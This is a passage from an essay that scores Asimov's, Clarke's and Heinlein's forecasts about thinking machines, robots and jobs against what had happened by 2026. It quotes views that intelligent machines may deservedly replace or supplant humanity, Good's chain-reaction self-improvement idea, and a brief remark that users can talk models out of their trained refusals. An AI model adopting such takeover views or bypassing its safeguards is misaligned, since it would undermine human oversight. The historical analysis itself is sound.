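Still, Asimov is right that slow signals do not limit a computer to the size of a brain. But his arithmetic gives no reason to think a bigger computer would be more intelligent. He says only that he has never heard of an upper limit to a computer's intelligence, and that whenever engineers fit more into a given space, the machine can do more. That was true, but doing more sums does not by itself bring a machine closer to having an idea. Heinlein relies on the same hope that size will produce intelligence when his computer Mike wakes up after passing a certain number of neurons.

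Asimov needed another argument for intelligence itself. People often asked him how a computer could possibly write a symphony or think of a new scientific theory, and he liked to reply, "And you can?" Most people can't, he argued, but a few geniuses can, and their heads contain only atoms and molecules in a particular order. If people arranged atoms in a suitably complicated order inside a computer, it would produce works of genius too. If its parts were bulkier than the brain's, the computer would just have to be bigger. The calculation about signals answers the objection that such a machine would be hopelessly slow.

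I see no easy way for a materialist to reject this. Anyone who accepts that the brain is a physical object whose thinking comes from how it is put together has to accept that some arrangement of matter thinks.

The argument does less to show how anyone would find the right arrangement, or whether the parts of a digital computer could be made to fit it. Evolution took more than three billion years to produce the only example we have.

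The best piece of foresight in the essay is Asimov's two-sentence reply to the complaint that computers do only what people program them to do. He argued that brains do only what their genes program them to do, that this program includes the ability to learn, and that a future computer's program would include it too.

Asimov was vaguer about timing. He said evolution's next step might take hundreds of years, or perhaps only decades, and that change would then speed up. That forecast can't be proved wrong before about the twenty-third century. He also suggested that if the machines were as kind as they were intelligent, they might let humans die out on their own and keep a few as pets.

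Asimov came back to the subject in "The Machine and the Robot", which bibliographies date to 1978 and which appears in *Visiones De Robot*, the Spanish edition of his 1990 collection *Robot Visions*. He asks why people fear machines. He doubts that the reason is injury, since cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year and nobody gives them up. He thinks people fear that machines will supplant them, as children supplant their parents. In the Greek myth, Cronos swallowed his children to prevent this, but Zeus overthrew him anyway and ruled better. Asimov ends with what he calls a cynical comment, that we may hate the intelligent machines and fight them, and they may still take our place and deserve it.

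### A skill he could not describe

On New Year's Eve 1982 Asimov appeared on an American television news programme. Open Culture's *Isaac Asimov Predicts the Future in 1982* quotes him as expecting computers "at the center of everything", with one in every house because everyone would want one. He expected robots to eliminate people's jobs rather than kill people, and said society would have to make sure that nobody who lost a job felt like a used-up dishrag. By replacement he now meant the loss of jobs, a much more ordinary sense than at Brockport.

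The following year he lectured on computers in a series that NASA and the College of William and Mary ran for NASA's twenty-fifth anniversary. NASA printed the talk in Burke, Bergman and Asimov's *The Impact of Science on Society* (1985). He asked whether computers would equal or surpass humans, and said there were several possible answers, "depending upon your mood".

Asimov suggested that, in a cynical mood, one might say intelligent machines were welcome to take over. Undirected evolution had taken three and a half billion years to produce a species with enough brains to guide the process, and that species was now designing its successor. But he also found the human brain astonishing. He gave it ten billion neurons, each a complicated system in itself and connected to between 50 and 500 others. Later estimates of both numbers are much higher, which would have strengthened his argument.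 He thought that even a computer with as many switches, just as intricately connected, might not be able to do what people do easily.

Asimov argued that computers were better than people at arithmetic only because arithmetic was trivial. Using a brain for it, he said, was like hammering nails with a delicate electronic instrument. He thought the brain was for insight, imagination and putting old things together in new ways, and his evidence was how he wrote. He typed as fast as he could, each word followed by a correct next word, until the story ended where it should. When people asked how he wrote so much, he told them, "I cut out the frills, like thinking." They laughed, but he meant it. He had no idea how his brain put the stories together, and he compared this to his foot hitting the brake before he could tell it to. He concluded that perhaps nobody would ever work out how to make a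 computer as good as a brain.

Asimov added that there might be no point in building a computer to write stories. Training a child from infancy to calculate would take enormous effort and produce only the equal of a two-dollar computer. He thought it would be just as silly to build a vastly complicated computer to write when the world was full of unemployed writers, whom society got for nothing "by the usual process".

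Hayadan's other translation, "Reflections on Personal Computers", makes the same case more briefly and adds that a computer only brings out what its user put in. The answer to 9 × 7, for example, is already contained in the question, and a person could find it by laying out nine piles of seven pebbles and counting them. The computer is faster and makes fewer mistakes, but a person with enough time and care would get the same result.

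This is a fair description of a payroll program, but it fails as a limit on machines because every mathematical theorem is contained in its axioms in the same sense. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that Pierre de Fermat wrote down around 1637, was "already contained in the input", but mathematicians could not find it until Andrew Wiles did in 1994. The argument also applies to people, because on Asimov's own account a brain is an arrangement of atoms that works on what its genes, senses and memory supply, so its conclusions would be contained in its input too.

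Asimov also argued from his own experience of writing. He knew only the simplest rules of grammar and seldom used them consciously, yet he wrote correctly and could tell at once when a sentence sounded wrong. Since he didn't know how he did this, he could not program a computer to do it. He thought a machine given dictionaries and rules might write quite well, even poetry of a kind, but without inspiration.

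This was close to the truth about programming in the early 1980s, and Garfinkel was still making the same point in 1997. Deep learning removed the obstacle. Today's language models learned grammar from an enormous number of sentences, much as Asimov must have learned it from the books in his local library, so nobody had to program the rules. The engineers who train them cannot explain in detail how the models choose a word.

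Asimov might have answered that what mattered was inspiration, not grammar. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon came close to testing inspiration in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They had writers with graduate training and several language models write passages in the style of fifty award-winning authors, and readers compared the passages without knowing which were human-written. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writers when the models had only instructions and some examples, but preferred the model after the researchers trained it further on an author's complete works.

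The improvement came from more examples rather than a better description of style, which counts against Asimov's argument. But the passages were at most 450 words long, and each imitated what an author had already invented. Asimov was impressed by his own ability to produce a whole story in the right order and stop in the right place, and the experiment provides little evidence about that ability.

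Asimov's view of computer errors has held up better. He thought the best protection against them was a person who could see that a result looked wrong, because the computer couldn't. AI assistants in 2026 can often check their own work, but people still have to catch some of their mistakes.

Asimov had already answered his own objection in "Our Intelligent Tools," where he said that a future computer would learn. He could not describe how he wrote, but he could easily have described how he learned to write, which was by reading a great deal and then writing a great deal. He does not seem to have connected this with his prediction about computers.

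Asimov's argument about unemployed writers is his weakest. He compared the cost of building a machine with the cost of a person, when he should have compared the cost of adding one more of each. Every new writer takes twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a company that has trained one model can run it for millions of customers.

### Different kinds of intelligence

In the lecture, Asimov also said he wasn't worried about computers overtaking us, because there is more than one kind of intelligence. He did well on intelligence tests, he said, because people like him wrote them, but he depended on a garage attendant to fix his car, and the attendant despised him and caught him out with a riddle. He argued that if people differed that much, a computer would differ from all of them. He expected computers to become as intelligent as people, but never in the same way. He liked the thought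 that there would "be two, not one of us," and believed the two would get further together than either could alone.

In "Intelligences Together", another essay in *Robot Visions*, Asimov writes that brains are made of protein and nucleic acid and come from more than three billion years of blind trial and error, while computers are made of metal and electric current and come from forty years of deliberate design. He argues that it would be strange if such different histories led to the same kind of mind. He also thinks we will very probably never program a computer to have intuition or the ability to see a problem whole, since we have not the slightest idea how to do it.

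"The New Profession", in the same book, concludes that robots will need their own psychologists and that we may learn more about human intelligence by comparing it with theirs than by studying it alone. Asimov also repeats an estimate that by 2003, the year he has Susan Calvin finishing college, there would be more than two million robot technicians in the United States and perhaps six million elsewhere. By the industry's count, only about 800,000 industrial robots were at work worldwide at the end of that year, about a tenth of the number of technicians forecast.

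His forecasts of what people would do with a computer at home were much better. *Isaac Asimov on His Hopes for the Future (Part Two)* reproduces half of his 1988 television interview with Bill Moyers. In it he describes outlets in every home, connected to enormous libraries, where anyone can ask about anything and learn at their own speed. Rich families had once hired a tutor for each child, he said, and schools had then had to give one teacher to many children, but the computer would let everyone have their own teacher. A child who asked only about baseball might end up learning mathematics through batting averages. Asimov had long been enthusiastic about computerised education. *The Science Fiction Dreams (1981) of Isaac Asimov, Reconsidered in 2013* (Jordan179, 2013) lists it seventh among the 28 dreams of the genre that he set out in a 1981 essay, just after robots and computers.

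The tutor Asimov described to Moyers finds reference material, as a well-indexed library would, and the child does the thinking. That was an accurate forecast of the internet for thirty years. Since 2022 it has understated what machines can do, because they can now write their own answers and explain them again if the child doesn't understand.

In another essay in *Robot Visions*, Asimov imagined people all over the world meeting through their computers in never-ending conventions, which they could join and leave as they pleased. He did not expect this to make people reclusive. He thought people with an obscure interest want to tell everyone about it, so the greater danger was that they would bore others.

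Asimov still believed in the Three Laws at the end of the decade. In the introduction to *Robot Visions*, he is confident that robots will grow more capable and that their makers will eventually build in the laws or some equivalent. In "The Robot as Enemy?" he worries about guard robots that throw out a company director who has forgotten his pass, and about weapons that fire without human supervision. He trusted that such accidents would convince people that the laws were useful, but so far they have not convinced weapons designers. Nobody could talk his fictional robot Robbie out of following the laws, which makes them a stronger safeguard than the refusals that AI companies train into their models, since users can sometimes persuade a model to drop those.

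### When he wrote the two essays

Hayadan's editors present their translations of two pieces by Asimov as evidence that he changed his mind. They write that good scientists do so when the facts demand it, and that Asimov did when the personal computer turned out to be another tool, not a substitute for human reason. They date "Our intelligent servants" to about thirty-five years before they published the page and "Reflections on Personal Computers" to about twenty. The page apparently went up in 2002, which would date the pieces to about 1967 and 1982.

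The later date is plausible because "Reflections on Personal Computers" shares much with the 1983 lecture, including the figure of ten billion neurons, the example of a person pointlessly trained to calculate, and the closing picture of people and computers working together.

The date of 1967 for the essay translated into Hebrew is almost certainly wrong. The essay appears to be "Our Intelligent Tools", which guides to *Robot Visions* date to 1977. In "Intelligences Together", Asimov says that "Our Intelligent Tools" suggested robots might become intelligent enough to replace us and that, given the human record, this might be no bad thing. His summary matches the translated essay exactly. The translated essay also ends by saying that the real danger is that computers will be ready too late to take over, a joke Asimov made to Wolf in October 1976. The supposed change of mind therefore took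 about five years, not fifteen.

The same guides date "Intelligences Together" to 1979, which is also doubtful. The essay mentions forty years of work on computers, which is a high figure for 1979. In "The New Profession", also dated 1979, Asimov writes that almost half a century has passed since he first wrote about Susan Calvin, who appeared in 1941. Both remarks fit the mid or late 1980s better, unless he updated the essays for the book.

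### Whether he changed his mind

Asimov arguably changed his mind about machine intelligence. In "Intelligences Together" he reconsiders his old suggestion that computers might replace humans and decides against it. In 1977 he had asked why a computer should not write a symphony. A few years later he thought a computer could not have his feeling for a sentence, and a garbled line near the end of the personal-computer essay seems to mean he doubted it ever would.

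A milder interpretation, that he only postponed the date, is weak because he had never given a very definite one. "Our Intelligent Tools" had allowed "hundreds of years, perhaps only tens." "Reflections on Personal Computers" still calls it conceivable that computers will one day show all the skills of the human brain, though "not in the foreseeable future," which hardly contradicts the earlier forecast.

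Asimov's 1983 lecture fits neither account well. He made both cases in turn and told his audience that the choice between them depended on their mood. He said that we might never make a computer as good as the brain, but finished by looking forward to computers as intelligent as we are. He knew that he sometimes contradicted himself, and in *66 Essays on the Past, Present and Future* (Asimov, 1987) he warned readers that the essays contradicted one another in rare cases, although he was referring to a very mixed collection and not to computers in particular.

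Asimov probably held both views for years and used whichever suited the occasion. He described intelligent machines as humanity's successors when writing bitterly about what people were doing to the planet, and as friends when addressing an audience worried about its jobs. He never stopped believing that a thinking machine was possible.

Asimov's idea of intelligence did change. In 1977 he wrote as if intelligence had a level that computers could reach and then pass. By 1983 he thought there were many kinds of intelligence, so it made little sense to ask whether humans or computers were ahead. The machines of 2026 partly support this later view, since a model that can solve mathematical olympiad problems may still do an ordinary office task badly. But the view does not provide the reassurance he wanted, because a machine with a quite different kind of intelligence from a novelist's can still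 put the novelist out of work if readers like its books. The view is also very hard to test, because Asimov could have attributed anything a computer learned to do to its own kind of intelligence.

### The forecasts for 2014 and 2019

Asimov made his checkable claims in the *New York Times* article and in one for the *Toronto Star*, which asked him at the end of 1983 to describe the world of 2019. The table lists his main claims from both articles about computers, robots and their effects.

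| Claim | For | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Robots exist but are neither common nor very good | 2014 | Correct |
| Robots do some gardening | 2014 | Correct; robot lawnmowers had been on sale since the 1990s |
| Much effort goes into cars that drive themselves | 2014 | Correct |
| Callers see as well as hear each other | 2014 | Correct |
| The same screen shows documents and books | 2014 | Correct |
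| An exhibition may show a slow robot housemaid that tidies up | 2014 | Ambiguous; laboratory robots did parts of this |
| Machines do nearly all routine jobs better than people | 2014 | Incorrect |
| All high-school students master binary arithmetic and computer languages | 2014 | Incorrect |
| With so little work left, boredom becomes a serious disease | 2014 | Incorrect |
| Computers settle into the home | 2019 | Correct |
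| Robots enter the home | 2019 | Correct, as vacuum cleaners |
| Routine clerical and assembly-line jobs disappear | 2019 | Ambiguous; many went and many stayed |
| Learning at a home computer revolutionises education | 2019 | Ambiguous; people could do it, but schools changed little |
| The painful move to computerised work is nearly over | 2019 | Incorrect |

Of the fourteen claims, seven were correct, four were incorrect and three were ambiguous. The hit rate is 64 per cent (7 ÷ 11) if the ambiguous claims are excluded and 50 per cent if they count as failures. Some of the hits were easy, since Bell was demonstrating a video telephone at the fair Asimov visited in 1964, and shops were selling home computers by 1983. His prediction that robots would still be poor after fifty years deserves more credit, because his own fiction had put Robbie, a robot nursemaid, in a family home by 1998.

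All four wrong forecasts in these two articles concern work and school, although Asimov believed that the effects of an invention were the part worth predicting. He expected machines to take over routine work much faster than they did, and then expected the upheaval to be over by about 2019, three years before the largest argument in decades about computers and jobs began.

Neither article has a machine that matches human intelligence. The computers Asimov predicted for 2014 run robot housemaids and cars, and in the *Toronto Star* he put the word "intelligent" in quotation marks. He had written about machines replacing humans only six years before the *Star* article, but he left this out when an editor asked him to forecast a particular year. His article about 2019 has nothing like GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced that February, which could continue a news story or a piece of fiction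 for several passable paragraphs.

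## Clarke's and Heinlein's published predictions and revisions

Arthur C. Clarke named several years in which a machine would match the human mind, while Asimov never named one. Robert Heinlein wrote that no such machine was likely before 2000. Clarke and Heinlein both reissued their predictions with new comments or altered wording, so readers can compare their views in middle age with their views decades later.

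### The chart in *Profiles of the Future*

Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962) is about what technology might one day do. He revised it in 1973, 1982 and 1999. In *Quotes*, Arsov (2025) copied long passages from the last edition and noted many of its differences from the first.

Clarke wrote in the introduction that his only concern was "with what, not with when", but he included a chart that dated inventions as far ahead as 2100. A member of a pilots' forum who posts as tinerj copied out part of the chart, including five entries about intelligent machines.

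| Entry | Year in the chart | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translating machines | 1970 | Correct, if bad translations count |
| Artificial intelligence | 2000 | Depends on what Clarke meant |
| Robots | 2020 | Correct for factory arms and vacuum cleaners, incorrect for anything like a person |
| Machine intelligence exceeds ours | 2080 | Not due |
| World brain | 2100 | Not due |

The years are approximate because copies of the chart differ. A global library is dated 2010 in tinerj's copy and 2005 on the book site Margins.

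Entries of one or two words are nearly impossible to score. Clarke's forecast of "artificial intelligence" came true three years early if he meant a program that could beat the world chess champion, but it was wrong if he meant a machine like HAL. Readers tend to choose the more generous interpretation. For example, tinerj suggests that the "world brain" might be the internet.

Clarke's chart puts eighty years between artificial intelligence and machines that surpass us. But in the chapter "The Obsolescence of Man", he wrote that machines could be more intelligent than people and "may well be so in the very near future". Arsov marks no change to that sentence, so the chapter and the chart probably disagreed from the start.

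Clarke's case in that chapter rests partly on how tightly engineers could pack components. In the 1950s a famous neurophysiologist had said that an electronic model of the brain would be as big as the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. Clarke replied that the estimate assumed vacuum tubes. Engineers could fit about 100,000 components into a cubic foot in the 1950s and, according to the revised text, hundreds of millions by the 1970s. By Clarke's figures, the brain has ten billion neurons in a tenth of a cubic foot, or 100 billion per cubic foot, about a thousand times the density engineers had reached by the 1970s. He thought a computer as powerful as a brain need be no bigger than a matchbox.

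Clarke was right about how tightly components could be packed. Since about 2020, the main chip in a high-end phone has had more than ten billion transistors, and it would easily fit in a matchbox. But Clarke, like Asimov in his calculation about signals, had only answered an objection to thinking machines, without showing how to build one.

He also quoted Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener warned that even if people can understand and criticise what a machine does, their criticism may come too late if the machine works much faster than they can think. This warning has held up better than the sums about components because it depends only on machines being fast, which computers already were, and not on their being cleverer than people.

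The revisions mostly updated the examples. In 1962 Clarke said a brain-scale computer could fit on one floor of the Empire State Building. By 1999 he said it would fit inside a skull, and added "Stop Press: now read 'matchbox'". He also added a sentence on Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. The chart lasted too. Author Wars' *Chart of the Future* lists it in an American hardback from Holt, Rinehart and Winston, which published the book in the 1980s.

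Clarke conceded in a postscript that building anything like HAL had proved far harder than enthusiasts for artificial intelligence imagined, and that some of their predictions now made "embarrassing reading". The plot had helped to fix HAL's birthday, but Clarke recalled thirty years later that even 1992 had seemed a reasonable date when he and Kubrick were working on the script between 1964 and 1968. By contrast, he wrote in his postscript to the chapter on communications that almost everything in it had happened, and far sooner than he had expected.

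### How the dates moved

On the BBC science programme *Horizon* in September 1964, Clarke predicted that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future would be machines, "the remote descendants of today's computers" (quoted in O'Toole 2026, *Quote Origin*). He called the computers of the day "complete morons" but said this would not be true "in another generation", when they would start to think. Eventually, he said, they would outthink their makers. He did not find this depressing, reasoning that humans had replaced the Neanderthals and should regard it as a privilege to be stepping stones to something higher.

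If a generation is thirty years, the forecast was that machines would start to think by 1994. They had not, unless playing strong chess counts as thinking. The second half of the forecast has no date.

Clarke was bolder around 1970. In a piece for the California Institute of Technology's magazine, he said that two events would make any discussion of the future meaningless: contact with intelligent aliens and the development of ultraintelligent machines. He said that both would happen but nobody knew when, then wrote a few sentences later that the machines would "probably happen by the year 2001". The rest of the article describes life in 2001, although his own argument implied that he probably couldn't know anything about it.

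This forecast was wrong. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) noted that nothing like HAL was close to existing, and an ultraintelligent machine would have to be far more capable than HAL.

In September 1999 the technology site Slashdot, citing Clarke's new collection *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds!*, reported that he expected ultraintelligent machines imminently. But this was almost certainly a reprinted forecast from 1968, because Slashdot's summary of the British mathematician I. J. Good's views follows a Clarke essay from that year almost phrase by phrase. In a 1999 postscript, Clarke admitted how hard the problem was.

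Clarke gave a new date two years later. Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100* describes the year-by-year chronology he published in *Reader's Digest* in 2001. He presented a version of it by video link on 30 November. Ray Kurzweil, who was on the panel, reported in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future* (2001) that Clarke predicted artificial intelligence would reach human level in 2020, giving the Earth two intelligent species, and that people would stop working in 2040. Hayadan, retelling the chronology, adds that the machines would go on developing faster after 2020.

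It is unclear how seriously to take this list. Clarke also predicted Prince Harry in space in 2013, himself in orbit on his hundredth birthday in 2017, and a dinosaur zoo in Florida in 2023. Eighteen of the entries Kurzweil printed have now reached their predicted dates. The only clear success is the prediction that a meteorite would hit the Earth in 2019, but meteorites hit the Earth every year. One or two other predictions arguably came true. Kurzweil thought the energy forecasts were at least a decade too early but praised the ones about intelligent machines.

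| Clarke's statement | Machines that think or match us | Machines that surpass us |
|---|---|---|
| Chart, 1962 | "Artificial intelligence" in 2000 | 2080 |
| *Horizon*, 1964 | Start to think in "another generation" | "Eventually" |
| Caltech magazine, about 1970 | No separate date | Probably by 2001 |
| Postscript, 1999 | Harder than expected; no new date | No date |
| Chronology, 2001 | 2020 | Some time after 2020 |

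Whether Clarke's date for human-level machines moved earlier or later depends on what he meant by "artificial intelligence" in 1962. If he meant a machine about as intelligent as a person, his date moved twenty years later, from 2000 to 2020. If he meant something more modest, only the chart's 2080 entry requires human-level ability, and by 2001 he had moved that date sixty years earlier, to 2020. The second reading seems slightly more likely, since it would be strange to expect machines to match human intelligence and then take eighty years to surpass it.

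The predicted date for machines to surpass us changed more clearly. Between 1962 and 1970 it moved nearly eighty years earlier. It then moved back toward the original date of 2080 by at least twenty years, but never reached it.

Clarke's horizon for such machines shortened with each forecast, from 38 years for the 2000 entry in the chart to 31 for the Caltech forecast and 19 for the 2020 one. The 2020 forecast failed, because human-level machines, by the definition used for scoring here, had not arrived by then and still have not in November 2026. It was nevertheless his closest, since ordinary people could hold a conversation with a computer two years after 2020, whereas in 2001 no such thing was in sight.

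### "The Mind of the Machine", claim by claim

Clarke set out his fullest case in *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay Playboy published in December 1968, eight months after the film *2001* came out. The essay gives few dates, though he wrote that human talents would lose their market value "long before" the late 21st century. The table lists the claims about machines and work.

| Claim | When due | Verdict in November 2026 |
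|---|---|---|
| A computer will be the best chess player in the world | "Eventually" | Correct, 1997 |
| Doubters will then say that chess doesn't involve real thinking | After that | Correct |
| People will keep playing chess, and play it better | After that | Correct |
| Automation will create more jobs than it destroys | "Some decades" from 1968 | Correct; American employment has roughly doubled |
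| It will be too late to decide how to live with ultraintelligent machines | "A few more years" | Incorrect |
| Arguments about whether machines think will fade away | "Slowly" | Not so far |
| Intelligent machines will improve themselves into ultraintelligent ones within a few machine generations | Once machines are intelligent | Not due |
| Nearly all human skills will lose their market value | Well before the late 21st century | Not due |
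| Handymen, gardeners, builders and fishermen will outlast office workers | Well before the late 21st century | Not due, but promising |
| Trained apes will take over many of those manual jobs | No date | No sign of it |

Clarke predicted the argument over computer chess very well. While he was writing, computers in California and Moscow were playing a match so badly that he joked no human could be helping either side. He imagined that when a machine finally won, die-hards would dismiss the win by saying chess had never needed thought. In 1996, after Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told the *New York Times* almost exactly this, saying that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

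Clarke assumed that anyone who said winning at chess didn't show general intelligence would be making an excuse. But Hofstadter had a fair point in saying so, because Deep Blue could not have explained what a bishop was. Winning at chess had looked like good evidence of general intelligence because every good player had been a person, who could do other things too.

Clarke deserves more credit than he gets for predicting that people would continue to play chess. He expected electronic grandmasters to act as "pacemakers", and leading players now prepare with programs that could beat any of them.

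Clarke took the self-improvement claim from Good. He wrote that once machines crossed the border of real intelligence, there would be a chain reaction, and that the whole change would be quick because a computer generation might by then last only a few months. This prediction can't be scored until people agree that the border has been crossed. AI companies do now release new models every few months and use current ones to help build the next. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice the earlier pace, which might be the start of Clarke's chain reaction or a one-time speedup from a good tool. The border has already turned out to be different from the line Clarke pictured machines crossing, because models can prove theorems and still fail at office work.

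Clarke's claim about jobs is the best part of the essay. He thought nearly everyone's skills would become as unsaleable as muscle power, and that the exceptions would be "distinctly non-white-collar". A handyman or a fisherman needs mobility, dexterity and alertness, and never does quite the same task twice, but does not need to process much information. Clarke published this twenty years before Moravec's *Mind Children*, and only four years after Asimov had cited a computer that translated Russian as grounds for proposing a robot housemaid.

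Clarke gave the same order as Moravec but did not share his explanation, because he thought such jobs called for little intelligence. He also did not hold to the order consistently. About two years later, in the Caltech piece, he described a house of the future full of "little slave robots" running around doing odd jobs and cleaning up.

So far, machines have gained abilities in the order Clarke's essay gave. The job market has not yet followed, or only slightly, and companies still employ many people to do office work. Clarke's forecast extends well into this century, so nobody can yet judge whether it was right.

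Clarke expected the few jobs left to people to go to specially bred anthropoids, somewhere between man and the great apes, and said nobody was mentioning this for fear of upsetting the trade unions. He repeated the prediction elsewhere, though it reads like a joke. Giant Freakin Robot's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicted The Future From 1964, And Did Pretty Well* quotes him on *Horizon* proposing apes, dolphins and whales as "intelligent and useful servants", and counts it as a miss. In the Caltech article he thought that a few decades of effort could produce a chimpanzee-like animal ten times as intelligent and better tempered, in time for the housewife of 2001. The essay gives no deadline for the apes, but the article implies one of 2001, and no such animal existed by then.

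Nothing in biology obviously ruled out breeding cleverer apes over a long enough time, but people did not want to do it. Attitudes to using apes at all also became stricter, so that in 2015 the US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting experiments on chimpanzees. Clarke had said in *Profiles* that he would mostly leave society out of his forecasts and stick to technology, which meant leaving out the social attitudes that mattered for this prediction.

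In the essay, Clarke described a program called Doctor, which imitated a psychiatrist so well that, by his account, 60 per cent of patients would not believe afterwards that it was a machine. He wasn't impressed, because Doctor used stock phrases to keep people talking about themselves, which to him showed only how little intelligence most conversation needs. He said a proper test should range over "the whole arena of human affairs" and last for hours. Today's language models can cover that range, but keeping up a conversation for hours is still harder for them.

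### Heinlein's list and his two sets of comments

Heinlein wrote the predictions in "Where To?" in 1950, and *Galaxy* magazine printed them in February 1952. Gizmodo's *Robert Heinlein’s predictions for the Year 2000 (from 1952)* quotes him explaining that he was bold because "cautious predictions are sure to be wrong". He believed that human achievement was rising along an ever steeper curve, and according to Black Gate he drew a graph of it. He commented on the list in 1965, for a collection published in 1966, and again in 1980 for *Expanded Universe*. *Robert Heinlein’s Famous Predictions* (Wright, 2007) presents the three versions side by side.

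Nineteen of the predictions are numbered and are mostly about what will happen. The last part is a list of "things we won't get soon, if ever", which includes time travel, faster-than-light travel and a permanent end to war. Two of its entries are about minds: "manlike robots with manlike reactions" and a real understanding of what thought is and how it relates to matter.

The items on Heinlein's 1950 list had no deadline, and "manlike" could have meant many things. In 1965 he said that everything on the list was conceivably possible but wildly unlikely by 2000. He also specified that he did not mean a machine that plays chess, so that nobody could claim victory by choosing a convenient definition. In 1980 he saw no point in saying more.

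Both of Heinlein's predictions held through 2000. Black Gate mentions Honda's Asimo, introduced late that year, as the nearest thing to an exception, but Asimo could only walk and had nothing like a person's reactions. A quarter of a century later, the entry on robots is partly in doubt, because a machine can now react in conversation much as a person would, though nobody has combined that ability with a body that can cope with an ordinary kitchen. Nobody has the understanding of thought that Heinlein had in mind either. Engineers built language models without it, so the two entries are less closely connected than they must have looked in 1950.

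Three years before Clarke's essay made fun of people who would say that chess wasn't thinking, Heinlein had said that a chess machine would not count. But Clarke was complaining about people who change the standard after a machine has met it, and Heinlein set his before any machine could beat a good player. Stating the standard in advance, as Heinlein did, makes it possible to score a forecast fairly.

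Heinlein made these comments at about the time he was writing *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which the computer Mike becomes self-aware and tells jokes. The novel is set in the 2070s, so it doesn't contradict him, but a reader who took Mike as his forecast would have missed that he thought manlike machines wildly unlikely in his readers' near future.

Heinlein's eighth prediction was the nearest he came to a forecast about the brain. He predicted that Freud would be seen as a pre-scientific pioneer and that an "operational psychology" based on measurement and prediction would replace psychoanalysis. In 1980 he thought this was beginning to come true, because younger psychologists knew some mathematics and understood how science confirms a theory, though he called their subject "still inchoate". By 2000 he was right about Freud's standing among research psychologists and about their use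 of measurement, but they were still poor at predicting what a particular person would do, so the fairest verdict is that the prediction's accuracy is ambiguous.

Heinlein also stood by his prediction of a continental air-traffic system run by an electronic "brain", although he admitted in 1980 that this might be wishful thinking. He had also predicted a house telephone that would take messages, transmit pictures and "answer simple inquiries". By 1980 he considered this prediction "trivial and timid", and predicted that home computers would be as common in 2000 as flush toilets. About half of American households had a computer that year, so his earlier prediction was more accurate.

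In the same comment, Heinlein disagreed with Clarke, who expected communications to do away with most personal contact in business. Heinlein said he accepted all of Clarke's arguments but rejected the conclusion. For twenty years after his own deadline, Heinlein looked clearly right. Fortune (2024) argues that remote work and emptying offices have since vindicated Clarke, but concedes that cities aren't obsolete.

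Heinlein's remaining comments show that he responded inconsistently when his forecasts went wrong. He cheerfully gave up some, such as his prediction that a breakthrough would make every existing house obsolete within fifteen years. In 1965 he wrote that he had fallen "flat on my face", and in 1980 he again admitted the mistake. He held on to others despite the evidence against them. He had predicted intelligent life on Mars, and although he thought spacecraft photographs made this look silly in 1965 and sillier in 1980, he refused to withdraw it and eventually told readers to call it a religious opinion. He defended his forecast about controlling gravity by pointing out that he had only said physicists would be trying.

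Revision measurably improved Heinlein's forecast of the American population. In 1965 he expected around half a billion Americans in 2000, but in 1980 he cut this to about 270 million. The census counted 281 million, so his error fell from 78 per cent too high to 4 per cent too low. Revision made his forecast about communism worse. He had predicted in 1950 that it would vanish, and he repeated this without qualification in 1965. By 1980 he was so dismayed by events that he thought only a Soviet conquest of the United States might bring down the Marxist countries within twenty years. The communist governments of eastern Europe began to fall in 1989.

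Heinlein changed the wording of his prediction about robots and thought only once, to make it stricter. Over the same thirty years, Clarke moved his date for superior machines by most of a century.

### Nerve, imagination and dates

Clarke opened *Profiles of the Future* with two chapters on how experts go wrong. In what he called a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. Clarke's best example is A. W. Bickerton, a professor who argued in 1926 that shooting a rocket at the Moon was impossible. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, and that nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, supplies less than 1,500 calories a gram. He concluded that the explosive could not lift even its own weight off the Earth.

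The figures were roughly right, but the fuel does not have to escape Earth. It can burn near the ground and give its energy to the payload. A shortfall of ten to one therefore means only that the rocket needs at least ten pounds of explosive for every pound it sends up, and in practice much more because of the weight of the tanks and engine. Kerosene and liquid oxygen also hold more energy than nitroglycerine, as others had already shown in print.

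A failure of imagination is more forgivable. The forecaster reasons correctly from what is known but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn what the stars were made of. Within a few decades, astronomers were using the spectroscope to identify elements in stars from their light.

Both ideas apply well to machine intelligence when the question is whether something can be done. The neurophysiologist who made the Empire State Building comparison repeated Bickerton's mistake by treating the vacuum tube as the only possible component. People who said that no computer could ever discuss a poem made Comte's mistake, because they could not have known about training a network on much of what humanity has written. Clarke would have correctly judged that computers could succeed in both cases.

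Clarke's rules are a poor guide to when things will happen. He concluded from the history of rockets that anything theoretically possible "will be achieved in practice", whatever the difficulties, if people want it enough. Elsewhere he said he could not imagine any possible feat taking more than a hundred years. Nearly all of his examples are of people who wrongly said something could not be done, so a reader who learned forecasting from those chapters would conclude that forecasters err only by doubting too much. He did not collect examples of people who wrongly said "soon", though his own chart would have supplied some, including its forecast of fusion power in 1990.

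In *Prelude to Space*, written in 1947, Clarke put the first Moon landing in 1978. Most people thought this wildly optimistic, but the landing took place nine years earlier, in 1969.

Comte's missing fact made his problem easier, but the facts Clarke lacked in 1970 mostly made his harder, above all how much work it takes to recognise a face or follow a conversation. Clarke assumed that undiscovered facts would help, which was itself a failure of imagination.

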